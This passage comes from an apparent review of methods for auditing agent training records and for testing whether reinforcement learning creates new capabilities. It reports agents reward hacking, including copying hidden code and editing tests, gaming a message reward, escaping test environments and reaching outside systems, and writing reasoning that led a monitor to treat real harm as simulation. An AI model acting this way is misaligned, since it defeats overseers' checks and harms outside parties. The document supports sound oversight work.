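| SWE-bench (iQuest-Coder-V1) | Using the project's history | 3.3% | 29th | 3rd |
| ImpossibleBench (GPT-5) | Editing test files | 1.1% | 91st | 4th |

The saving ranges from 6-fold to about 23-fold. But these behaviours were common enough that a reviewer reading at random would have found each within about a hundred actions. A 23-fold saving on a search of 30,000 trajectories would still leave about 1,300 to read. Zhong and colleagues also warn that a behaviour from a single run may be too rare to form a visible cluster, so the saving could be much smaller for rare behaviours, where it is most needed.

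The comparison between groups made a big difference on only one of the three benchmarks. When the researchers removed it and ranked actions by the group's own density, the first case on ImpossibleBench fell from 4th to 62nd. The first case stayed 1st on one of the other benchmarks and fell from 3rd to 4th on the other. The summaries mattered more on SWE-bench, where the first case fell to 31st without them. Cheaper language models worked about as well as the default ones. Processing 11,855 actions with the default models cost about $35, or roughly $3,000 per million.

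### The flaw in Commit0

The Commit0 case was previously unknown. In Commit0, an agent has to rewrite code that was removed from a software library, but the project's history still contained the original. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models, a cluster of commands for viewing this history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. The agent had been looking through old versions, finding the missing code and copying it.

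The researchers told the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the history and reran the tests. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, presumably because it now had to write the code itself. Four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. If there were 16 tasks, as the scores suggest, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight to solving three, and the others each solved two fewer. A loss of two tasks could partly be chance, but MiniMax-M2.5's larger drop and the copied code in its records leave little doubt that copying had raised its score.

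All three sets of records came from tests. Using the method on training records requires choosing groups to compare, such as early and late checkpoints, or one kind of task and all the others. If a behaviour is equally common in every group, the densities cancel and it does not stand out. A comparison of checkpoints would therefore tend to miss an exploit that the base model already used just as often. Comparing tasks might still find the exploit if it works on only some of them.

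A reviewer can add these findings to an ordinary judge's prompt, but this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to a judge's prompt. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught rose from 36% to 44%, but the share caught by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58%. They suggest that the examples led GPT-5.4-mini to focus on those patterns and neglect others. Anyone who adds examples to a judge's prompt should test it again on labelled cases.

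### Following behaviour through a training run

The Diplomacy records come from actual training. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to play this seven-player game of negotiation and conquest. They studied two runs, one that improved and one that did not. Each run had 25 batches of 128 games, for a total of 6,400 trajectories across both. Most of their analysis used a sample of 900 from the successful run, so they would probably have missed anything as rare as 1 in 10,000.

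Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads a text, it represents each token internally as a list x of several thousand numbers, which researchers have generally found hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W and b are numbers that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A second layer tries to rebuild x from z, giving an approximation x̂. In the basic version, training minimizes

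‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor. The second term grows with the size of the entries in z, and λ sets its weight. The network does best when it represents each token with a few entries that capture recurring patterns. Researchers call each entry a feature. One feature might be active on royal titles and another on offers of alliance.

Yan and colleagues ran the transcripts through Gemma 3, rather than the model they had trained, and used an existing autoencoder for Gemma with about 262,000 features. Someone who has the records but not the trained model's weights can therefore use the method. However, the features describe the text, so they can't reveal anything about the trained model that isn't reflected in its output.

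For each feature, the researchers measured how active it was in the agent's own words and tool calls, and whether that activity rose or fell over training. A language model then described what the most active passages had in common. Many features meant little on their own, so the researchers grouped similar ones. One group of four features represented speaking like Napoleon or an emperor, a habit that grew stronger during training. For comparison, the researchers had language models summarize the games, summarize those summaries for each batch, and propose what had changed.

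To test a hypothesis about how behaviour changed during training, the researchers showed a language model two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked it which came first. They counted the hypothesis as supported if giving it to the model significantly improved the answers. In one further study, three developers of the game environment rated the hypotheses. In another, 32 volunteers tried to sort excerpts by hand.

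| Source of the proposal | Held up in the automated test | Average helpfulness rating from developers | Improved volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 | Not tested |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 | 1 of 6 |

The developers gave their highest ratings to the proposals that did worst in the automated test. Part of the reason may be that the test used excerpts of 250 tokens, which can show a royal title but not a strategy that unfolds over a whole game, the sort of thing the summaries described. The results for volunteers ranged from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 28, with only about 15 responses per proposal. In the worst case, a proposal about the use of foreign languages, several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language. So even when experts find a description of what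 changed in training convincing, it still needs to be checked against the records.

### When a rewarded habit spreads

The most useful discovery in the Diplomacy records was that the agent had begun sending duplicate messages, which a feature revealed. The reward included 0.02 for each message sent during the movement phases, to encourage negotiation, and 1 for each supply centre (a territory that counts toward winning), so fifty messages were worth as much as one captured centre. While investigating by hand, the researchers noticed that the agent was also writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward. A simple text search confirmed that both habits became more common late in training.

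Yan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking that spilled over into a similar action. Alternatively, the same successful attempts may have contained both kinds of duplicate, so training reinforced them together. Repeating the run without the message reward would help to establish whether that reward caused the diary habit, but a run at this scale costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the study has only one successful run.

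Anthropic noticed something similar in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traced the habit to training environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also added many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the environments. In both cases the odd behaviour on unrewarded tasks was harmless, but it pointed to a problem with the reward elsewhere.

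The failed Diplomacy run shows that records can reveal a problem before the reward does. The failed run and the successful one earned similar rewards until batch 9. But from batch 6, an autoencoder feature linked to the tool call that ends a phase of the game rose in the successful run and stayed flat in the failed one, whose agent never learned to use that call properly. At that point, a simple classifier using 20 features could already tell the runs' trajectories apart fairly well. However, the researchers found these differences in hindsight, when they knew how both runs had turned out. Counting how often each agent ended a phase correctly might have given the same warning without an autoencoder.

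### Comparing the same tasks before and after

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) started with simple counts in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, the report on the open project OpenThoughts-Agent. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 100 software tasks, three times before reinforcement learning and three times after. The training data consisted of short programming problems, so the test tasks were new to the model.

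| Average per attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 40.5 | 53.3 |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Tokens of marked reasoning | 30.3 | 65.4 |
| Phrases in which the agent corrects itself | 0.63 | 1.14 |

The trained agent worked longer and corrected itself more. It solved 18 tasks it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. GPT-5 compared 30 pairs of attempts and preferred the trained agent's in 25.

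Raoof and colleagues argue that this was a real improvement rather than reward hacking, because an agent exploiting a fragile parser would make fewer faulty tool calls, not more. They also note that calls declaring the task complete rose from 1.9% to 3.0% of all tool calls, which they consider inconsistent with an agent that had learned to stop early for reward. This second argument is weak, because the figures imply that such calls rose from about 0.6 to 1.2 per attempt. The longer attempts are better evidence that the agent was not stopping early.

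The newly solved tasks are the strongest evidence, but they rule out only exploits that fail on the test. The tasks came from SWE-bench, where agents in some environments had been able to copy the fix from the project's history. Someone would have to check the 18 successful attempts for copied fixes, which would take far less time than reading all 300.

A second training run with the same starting model and method, but different data, had the opposite effect. Tool calls fell by 8%, marked reasoning by 42% and self-corrections by 59%. The two comparisons evidently used different test tasks, because the starting model corrected itself 0.63 times per attempt in one and 19.7 times in the other. This may explain some of the contrast. Still, it would be unwise to assume that reinforcement learning always changes exploration in the same direction.

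Counts like these take little compute and are easy to repeat for every checkpoint. But they average over many attempts, so an extra action in one attempt out of 10,000 would not visibly change them.

### What written reasoning adds, and where it misleads

A model's written reasoning can reveal a purpose that the action alone does not. If an agent deletes a file, its reasoning may show whether it was clearing disk space or removing a failed test. The reasoning can also reveal harm that is otherwise hard to spot. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the records of an internal research model that had broken into outside systems. The monitor flagged the incident, but it would probably have missed it if the model had not written about the harm it was doing.

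Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, but the same monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

These two cases call for opposite settings, so it makes sense to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to review anything that either run flags. This raises the number of false alarms, but the first run can see any bad intention stated in the reasoning, and the second can't be misled by the model's justifications. A model's reasoning can also mislead people. In July, Anthropic concluded from its models' reasoning that they had believed real targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have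 made such strong claims based on the reasoning alone.

Reasoning can also become easier or harder to monitor during training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, measured this in two small models. They added hints to questions and tested whether another model, the monitor, could tell from the reasoning when a hint had affected the answer. Their score multiplies the share of affected answers that the monitor recognizes by the share of unaffected answers that it clears. A monitor that recognizes 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

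During the first 300 steps of training, scores rose with every kind of training data. After that, the gains shrank or reversed:

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |

Better task performance did not reliably come with more readable reasoning, and on some tests readability fell as performance rose. Harder questions also led to lower readability scores. A monitor that works on an early checkpoint may therefore do worse on a later, more capable one, so a team that relies on it should retest it during training.

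Training can also make an agent's written reasoning less reliable as evidence, since an agent that loses reward for what it writes may learn to hide its reasoning. Anthropic tries to keep written reasoning out of its rewards for this reason, but found in 2026 that several configuration errors had included it in a fraction of its training runs. Before treating a lack of suspicious reasoning as evidence of good behaviour, a reviewer should find out whether the reasoning ever affected the agent's reward.

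### The scale and the gaps of Anthropic's scans

The largest published searches of agent records began after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic started checking its own hacking tests two days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and, within a day, identified three incidents involving six runs. That is about 1 run in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six.

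The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the records for about three months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The first scan was also incomplete. To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs with internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. A better detector would not have caught this incident, because the detector never received the transcripts.

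Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, but it has limits. A scan with only a 47% chance of catching any given incident would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four. The filter was also designed to detect one particular fault, so an agent that cheated on a task without leaving any sign of a network address would not have reached the second stage. The second-stage reviewer was a language model, which might accept a persuasive explanation, as the monitor did with Mythos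 5.

### A workable order of checks

It makes sense to start with checks that use few resources and don't rely on what the agent wrote, and to have people review only the records that most need it.

1. Count the records. Compare the list of transcripts with the list of jobs that the computers actually ran, and find out why any are missing. Note which runs had internet access according to the network settings, not according to the prompt.
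2. Check system logs and network alerts. Look for outgoing connections, new accounts, unusual use of processors and changes to files outside the task's folder, then match their times to individual trajectories. Alibaba's team traced ROME's cryptocurrency mining this way after a firewall alert. Cheating inside the sandbox, such as editing a test, may not trigger any alert.
3. Plot simple counts for every checkpoint and type of task, including tool calls, errors, repeated actions, timeouts and running time. Look closely at successes that came unusually fast, like those of MiniMax-M2.5.
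4. Search for known faults with rules and a language-model judge. Tell the judge what the environment makes possible, and run it with and without the agent's reasoning. Mix in some invented cases to measure how many it catches.
5. Search for unknown faults by comparing groups, for example with Hodoscope. Try more than one comparison, since a behaviour that is equally common in early and late checkpoints may still differ between tasks.
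6. Read whole trajectories, including some chosen at random. If 3,000 random trajectories contain no case of a behaviour that a reader would recognize, its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.
7. Turn every confirmed discovery into a new rule or instruction, and run it on the old records too.

Teams also have to act on the results. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. In some cases, monitors had already flagged a faulty environment, but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm and left it in training. To reduce this risk, a team can require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck a sample of the dismissed warnings.

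## Testing whether training created a capability

Training records can show that an agent did something unexpected, but not where the ability came from. Suppose that, late in training, a coding agent starts to look for a password in a configuration file and use it to log in to a second machine. If the base model could already do this, other agents built on it probably can too, and going back to an earlier checkpoint would make the behaviour rarer without removing the ability. If training taught the agent to combine the two steps, the training tasks and reward are probably the cause. To find out which happened, someone has to run the base model and the trained agent many times on the same tasks.

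### Counting successes over many attempts

A model's average success on a single attempt, pass@1, shows how often it succeeds. To find out whether it can succeed at all, researchers use pass@k with a larger k. They draw n attempts at a problem, count the c successes and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The formula therefore gives the share of all possible batches of k attempts that contain at least one success. For 2 successes in 64 attempts,

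pass@1 = 1 − 62/64 ≈ 0.03

pass@16 = 1 − (48 × 47)/(64 × 63) ≈ 0.44

The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − 2/64)¹⁶, treats 2/64 as the exact success rate and gives 0.40. On average, this formula underestimates the true value.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Two successes in 64 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 11%, and so with a pass@16 from 6% to 84%. Researchers therefore average pass@k over many problems to estimate the share that the model would solve within k attempts.

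The attempts also have to be independent. If an agent leaves notes or changed files behind, the next attempt starts from a different state, so testers need to restore the whole environment between attempts.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

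An example with two problems shows how training can raise one score and lower the other:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | Over 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In one of their own training runs, Yue and colleagues found that pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They conclude that training makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, but that it also loses some others. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

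They also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. These solutions resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. This supports their conclusion, but the check covered only two problems, with 16 responses from each model.

A more useful check was to test a distilled model, trained on text written by a stronger model. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the test can detect when training has widened a model's range of abilities.

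*What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports the same narrowing in 2026, in the comparison of Qwen3-4B-Base with its trained version on 120 problems from AIME:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

### Guessing, contamination and the sampling budget

Some of the base model's successes after many attempts could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. It would solve 99% of four-option multiple-choice questions within 16 attempts.

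Guessing seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues left multiple-choice questions out of their visual tests and read the reasoning on problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On the school-level test GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six problems, excluding a seventh that the researchers could not classify. Base models also caught up on programming problems, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck.

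Contamination means that the test problems appeared in a model's training data, and its effect depends on the stage of training. If the problems were in the base model's original training text, the base model may reproduce memorized answers, and reinforcement learning will seem to have added nothing. If they were among the reinforcement learning problems, the trained model may have memorized the answers, and training will seem to have created a skill. New problems avoid both errors, and software can generate many of them.

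The number of samples limits what a tester can conclude from the base model's failures. If the base model fails 64 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 4.6%. If the trained model then succeeds 40% of the time, the tester can conclude that training raised the rate about ninefold or more, but not that the base model lacked the ability.

Two models given the same number of attempts may also use different amounts of computation. In the AIME comparison, the trained model's responses averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's averaged 3,248, so the base model could have made about twice as many attempts with the same number of tokens.

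Even a small change to the prompt can affect a model's score. The trained model usually began its responses with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. A tester who had not tried this would have credited the whole gain to reinforcement learning, so it makes sense to try several prompts on the base model before deciding what training added.

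### New combinations of old skills

If the base model already solves most problems within 256 attempts, training has little room to improve pass@256. Yuan, Chen and colleagues raise this objection to earlier comparisons in their research blog post, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They argue that the pessimistic conclusion of those comparisons holds only for tasks on which the base model already does well with many attempts.

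*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with functions that change strings of letters. If f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, for example, then f turns "cat" into "tac" and g turns that into "tacc". A model first learned the individual functions by ordinary next-token training, then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The paper reports that the model learned combinations it had not seen and improved on problems that combined more than two functions, although it had not trained on any that long. Next-token training on the same data produced neither gain.

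Reinforcement learning on the individual functions did not teach the model to combine them. But after the model learned to combine functions in one task, it could do the same in a different task if it already knew that task's individual skills. A model that learns to combine skills on harmless tasks might also get better at combining skills whose combination is harmful, though the experiments did not test this.

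*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result in an environment where the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen before reinforcement learning. The model rewrote strings of symbols step by step and received a reward only for the right final answer. This training led it to solve problems that the model before reinforcement learning rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

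Whether models learn to combine skills seems to depend on the kind of combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills mostly failed when a problem required two of them. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs to simulate moving objects, and their success on unseen combinations, such as moving boxes with gravity, rose from near zero to 60–70%. Success stayed near zero on simulations with a qualitatively new kind of motion. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that its results on combinations differ from *OMEGA*'s because a program can merge two existing modules, whereas the mathematical problems require a new line of reasoning.

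Even within one task, some combinations of skills are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. An expression such as (a + b) × (c − d) is shallow and balanced, while a − (b × (c + d)) is deeper and nested to the right. Models learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones, and stayed weak on those nested to the right. An average pass@k over all problems would hide this difference, so testers should also compare results by type of problem.

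### When combining fails

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found no such gain unless the model had seen some combinations first. They replaced the numbers in arithmetic problems with made-up symbols so that the model could not simply rely on the arithmetic it already knew. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it had to work back from the result to the starting number.

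Researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to work through the operations forward, backward, or both. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on longer problems of six to nine steps.

| Methods taught beforehand | pass@1 before reinforcement learning | pass@1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods had been choosing between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to match the method to the problem, and it then made fewer mistakes within each method. The researchers saw no new methods. Amplification can therefore make a model far more capable in practice without adding to the methods it knows.

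In a separate experiment, the model had to solve three to five problems in sequence, using each answer in the next problem. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to these longer sequences if its earlier training had included two-problem sequences, but produced no improvement if that training had included only single problems, even though the model already had the individual skills.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the results from string functions. A possible explanation is that their reinforcement learning started with longer sequences. Suppose a model solves every part correctly but moves successfully from one part to the next only 5% of the time. It would solve a two-part problem once in 20 attempts, but a five-part problem only about six times in a million. Training could reinforce success on two-part problems much more easily than on five-part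 ones.

They also leave open whether longer training gives a different result. They cite *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that continued training on hard problems can produce new reasoning abilities.

### Testing the path to a full solution

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) directly tests whether a model must produce some complete solutions before reinforcement learning can help. The task has two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem requires two to four operations and uses both F and G. A program checks every step, and the model receives a reward only if all are correct.

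Qu used worked examples to teach the operations to three small models. Some versions learned only F, and others learned both F and G. Some then received 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. Qu tested every version on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts at each, then trained it with GRPO in three separate runs. The table shows pass@1 before GRPO and the average pass@1 of the three runs after it.

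| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2% | 0.1 → 23.4% | 0.5 → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2% | 54.8 → 97.9% | 4.6 → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8% | 96.0 → 98.9% | 19.2 → 86.8% |

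The models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, yet none solved any test problems before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, both Qwen models still solved none, but Gemma solved some. Gemma may have improved because it could already solve a few training problems before reinforcement learning. Its training logs show at least one success in 64 attempts on 6 of the 2,000 problems.

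If Gemma solved each of those six problems only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. Qu's test had 9,600 attempts, so a model with that success rate would have a 64% chance of failing all of them. Gemma could therefore score zero on a fairly large test and still succeed often enough for training to build on. After training, Gemma solved nearly half of the test problems on the first attempt, although the published average does not show how much the three runs differed.

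More generally, training used for elicitation understates a capability if the model does not explore.

The models that learned F and then saw 300 combinations were right at most 1% of the time when Qu asked them to perform G alone, but they used G correctly within some full solutions. A tester who checked for a hazardous skill only in isolation could therefore wrongly conclude that a model lacked it.

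### Three regimes

Qu uses two measurements to predict what reinforcement learning will do. "Full-solution support" is how readily the model already produces complete solutions, estimated by pass@k at the largest practical k. "Primitive coverage" is how well the model performs each necessary step when given the starting point and told which operation to use. Coverage equals the lowest score among the steps, so a model that scores 99%, 98% and 20% has a coverage of 20%.

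| Complete solutions | Individual steps | Regime | What to expect from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common enough to sample | Reliable | Amplification | pass@1 rises more than pass@k |
| Very rare or absent | Reliable | Composition-limited | Both rise if training reaches some complete solutions; otherwise neither does |
| Very rare or absent | Unreliable | Acquisition-limited | Probably little gain until the model learns the missing steps |

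If a model produces complete solutions but fails at the individual steps, Qu treats this as a sign that the measurements are wrong. The model may be solving the problem another way, recalling an answer, or misunderstanding the steps when they are tested separately.

For the composition-limited regime, Qu also suggests supplying the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often the model finishes it. If a model solves a four-step task 2% of the time alone but 70% of the time when given the first two steps, the difference suggests that it has trouble getting started or linking steps together. In the case of the coding agent with the password, if the base model logs in reliably when given the password but never looks for it, testers should examine whether training taught it to search.

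This framework explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts, so amplification was the most likely result. The string-function experiments tested combinations that the model had not yet learned.

The evidence for the second measurement is weaker. Reinforcement learning worked with 100 combinations when models had also been taught G separately, but not when they had learned only F. But Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring individual steps improves predictions once full-solution support is known. There is also no principled rule yet for where one regime ends and the next begins. The boundary depends on how many attempts the training run will make, and a real task can be divided into steps in many ways.

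### The base model barrier

A theoretical result from 2026 helps to explain why complete solutions matter so much. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a simplified language model that must produce one correct response of N tokens, with k possible tokens at each position. Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α. To reduce the error rate to ε, training then needs to check a number of responses that grows roughly as

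(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

where γ measures how clearly the correct next token stands out from the others. If α is 1%, 1/α is only 100. But if the base model does no better than chance, α is 1/kᴺ. With 10 possible tokens and 20 positions, 1/α is 10²⁰, which no training run could afford.

With a reward after every correct token, N × k replaces 1/α in the worst case, which is 200 instead of 10²⁰ in the same example. Similarly, a combination lock with 20 dials is much easier to open if it clicks as each dial reaches the right number than if the only feedback is the lock opening when all 20 are right.

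A good average score does not remove the barrier. Training can bring the error rate below 5% only if it succeeds on some of the hardest problems, so the result depends on the base model's success rate on roughly the hardest 5%. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, on some tasks, any algorithm that receives only a reward for the final answer would fail.

In one simulation, the base model assigned the correct response a probability below one in a trillion for 4 of 32 kinds of problem. Training with a final reward made no progress on those four in about 4 million attempts, but training with step-by-step rewards did.

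The theorem assumes that only the model's last layer learns, that every problem has exactly one correct response, and that the reward is never wrong. Real tasks often have many solutions. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows that some tasks have this barrier but not how common those tasks are. Gemma went from a handful of successes to solving nearly half of a new set of problems, which suggests that what a model learns from a few examples can spread quickly when the problems are alike.

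The form of the reward therefore matters when testing a base model before training. If the model will earn reward only for finishing the task, finding no complete solutions in a very large sample is some reassurance. That result is much less reassuring if the model will also earn reward for partial progress, because training can then build the solution one step at a time.

### The decisions that training changes

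pass@k shows whether a model reaches a solution, but not what training changed along the way. To find out, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes an experiment in which a base model writes a solution with occasional help from its trained version. At each token, a program compares the two models' preferred choices. If they agree, the base model continues by sampling as usual. If they differ, the program uses the trained model's choice.

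The base and trained models disagreed on only about 4% of tokens, yet using the trained model's choices for those tokens raised the base model's pass@1 on AIME from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so the replacements recovered about 90% of the gain. Each replaced token also changes what the base model writes next, and responses grew to nearly twice their usual length.

In a sample of successful solutions, about 75% of the borrowed words were ordinary content words rather than obvious signs of careful reasoning, and fewer than 3% were openings or pauses such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's score to 4.5%. Where the two models disagreed, using the base model's preferred word recovered much less of the gain than using the trained model's. Training had therefore changed which word the model chose at particular points, and simple imitation did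 not reproduce this change.

The combination of models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%. The trained model had therefore learned choices that could help solve more problems than it solved by itself. According to the paper, this does not prove that training created new lines of reasoning, because the combination is a third system and 256 attempts cannot show everything a base model might write.

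This blurs the distinction between amplifying a capability and creating a new one. A base model that almost never does something alone may do it if only a few of its decisions are changed. Safety testers may learn more by measuring how much help the base model needs than by trying to prove that it lacks the capability.

### Agents with tools and larger models

There is still little evidence on agents that use tools. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them. The main tasks were inserting and deleting items in data structures such as arrays and search trees. Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for mixed sequences. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and usually maintained or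 improved performance on single operations.

They explain part of this with a bound on errors. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of single operations, and a sequence of 20 presents the same mix of situations, the chance of failure is at most 20 × 1%, or 20%. But sequences also create situations that single operations rarely include, which makes the bound much weaker. A model can even be perfect on single operations and still fail when it has to combine results from several earlier steps.

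The team then ran a small pilot with a 4-billion-parameter model on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test in which models turn requests into tool calls. Training on requests that needed one call did not carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both. This supports testing whole tool-using tasks as well as individual calls. However, the pilot's calls were parallel, so it does not cover long tasks in which each call depends on the previous result.

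Evaluators may test longer tasks only a few times because each attempt takes longer to run. Suppose an agent fails a task three times before training and solves it afterwards. It may already have been able to solve the task before training, since an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time.

Agent training may also create more new capabilities than training on mathematics does. A model solving a written problem has only the prompt and its own text to work with, while an agent gets new information from its tools, such as an error message that shows how a server is set up. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction could be one reason the training they studied produced no new reasoning. AlphaZero had no base model and gained all its skill through interaction.

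The language models in these experiments have 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and many of the tasks are artificial, so results such as the 300 examples that Qu's models needed are unlikely to carry over to the largest commercial systems. Those systems learn from far more varied text, so they have probably seen more combinations of skills. They may also go through several rounds of reinforcement learning. In that case, the right comparison is with the checkpoint just before the round under study, and a second comparison with the original model can show whether an earlier round introduced the ability.

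The sampling problem is likely to be worse for large systems, because longer training runs can reach rarer solutions. If a model finds a complete solution once in a million attempts, a training run of 100 million attempts would include about 100 successes, but a test the size of Qu's, done before training, would have only a 1% chance of finding one.

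## Charting what a trained agent can do

Testers can check whether training created a capability only after someone has noticed it, and a trained agent may have capabilities that nobody has noticed. Pass@k can't reveal these because it only applies to tasks that someone has already written down. Testers therefore need a way to list the agent's repertoire, meaning the outcomes it can reliably bring about, without knowing in advance what belongs on the list. They can search for behaviours and collect them in an archive, give the agent carefully chosen instructions and work out what each capability requires and causes, or have a language model invent tests.

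### Collecting behaviours in an archive

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, a widely used archive method. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features that describe a behaviour, then divides each feature into ranges. Each combination of ranges forms a cell, and the program looks for the best-performing behaviour in each cell.

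Suppose a tester wants to know where a warehouse robot can go. The features are the robot's final east–west and north–south positions, with 10 ranges each, which makes 100 cells. Performance is the share of battery charge left at the end, from 0 to 1. The search works as follows:

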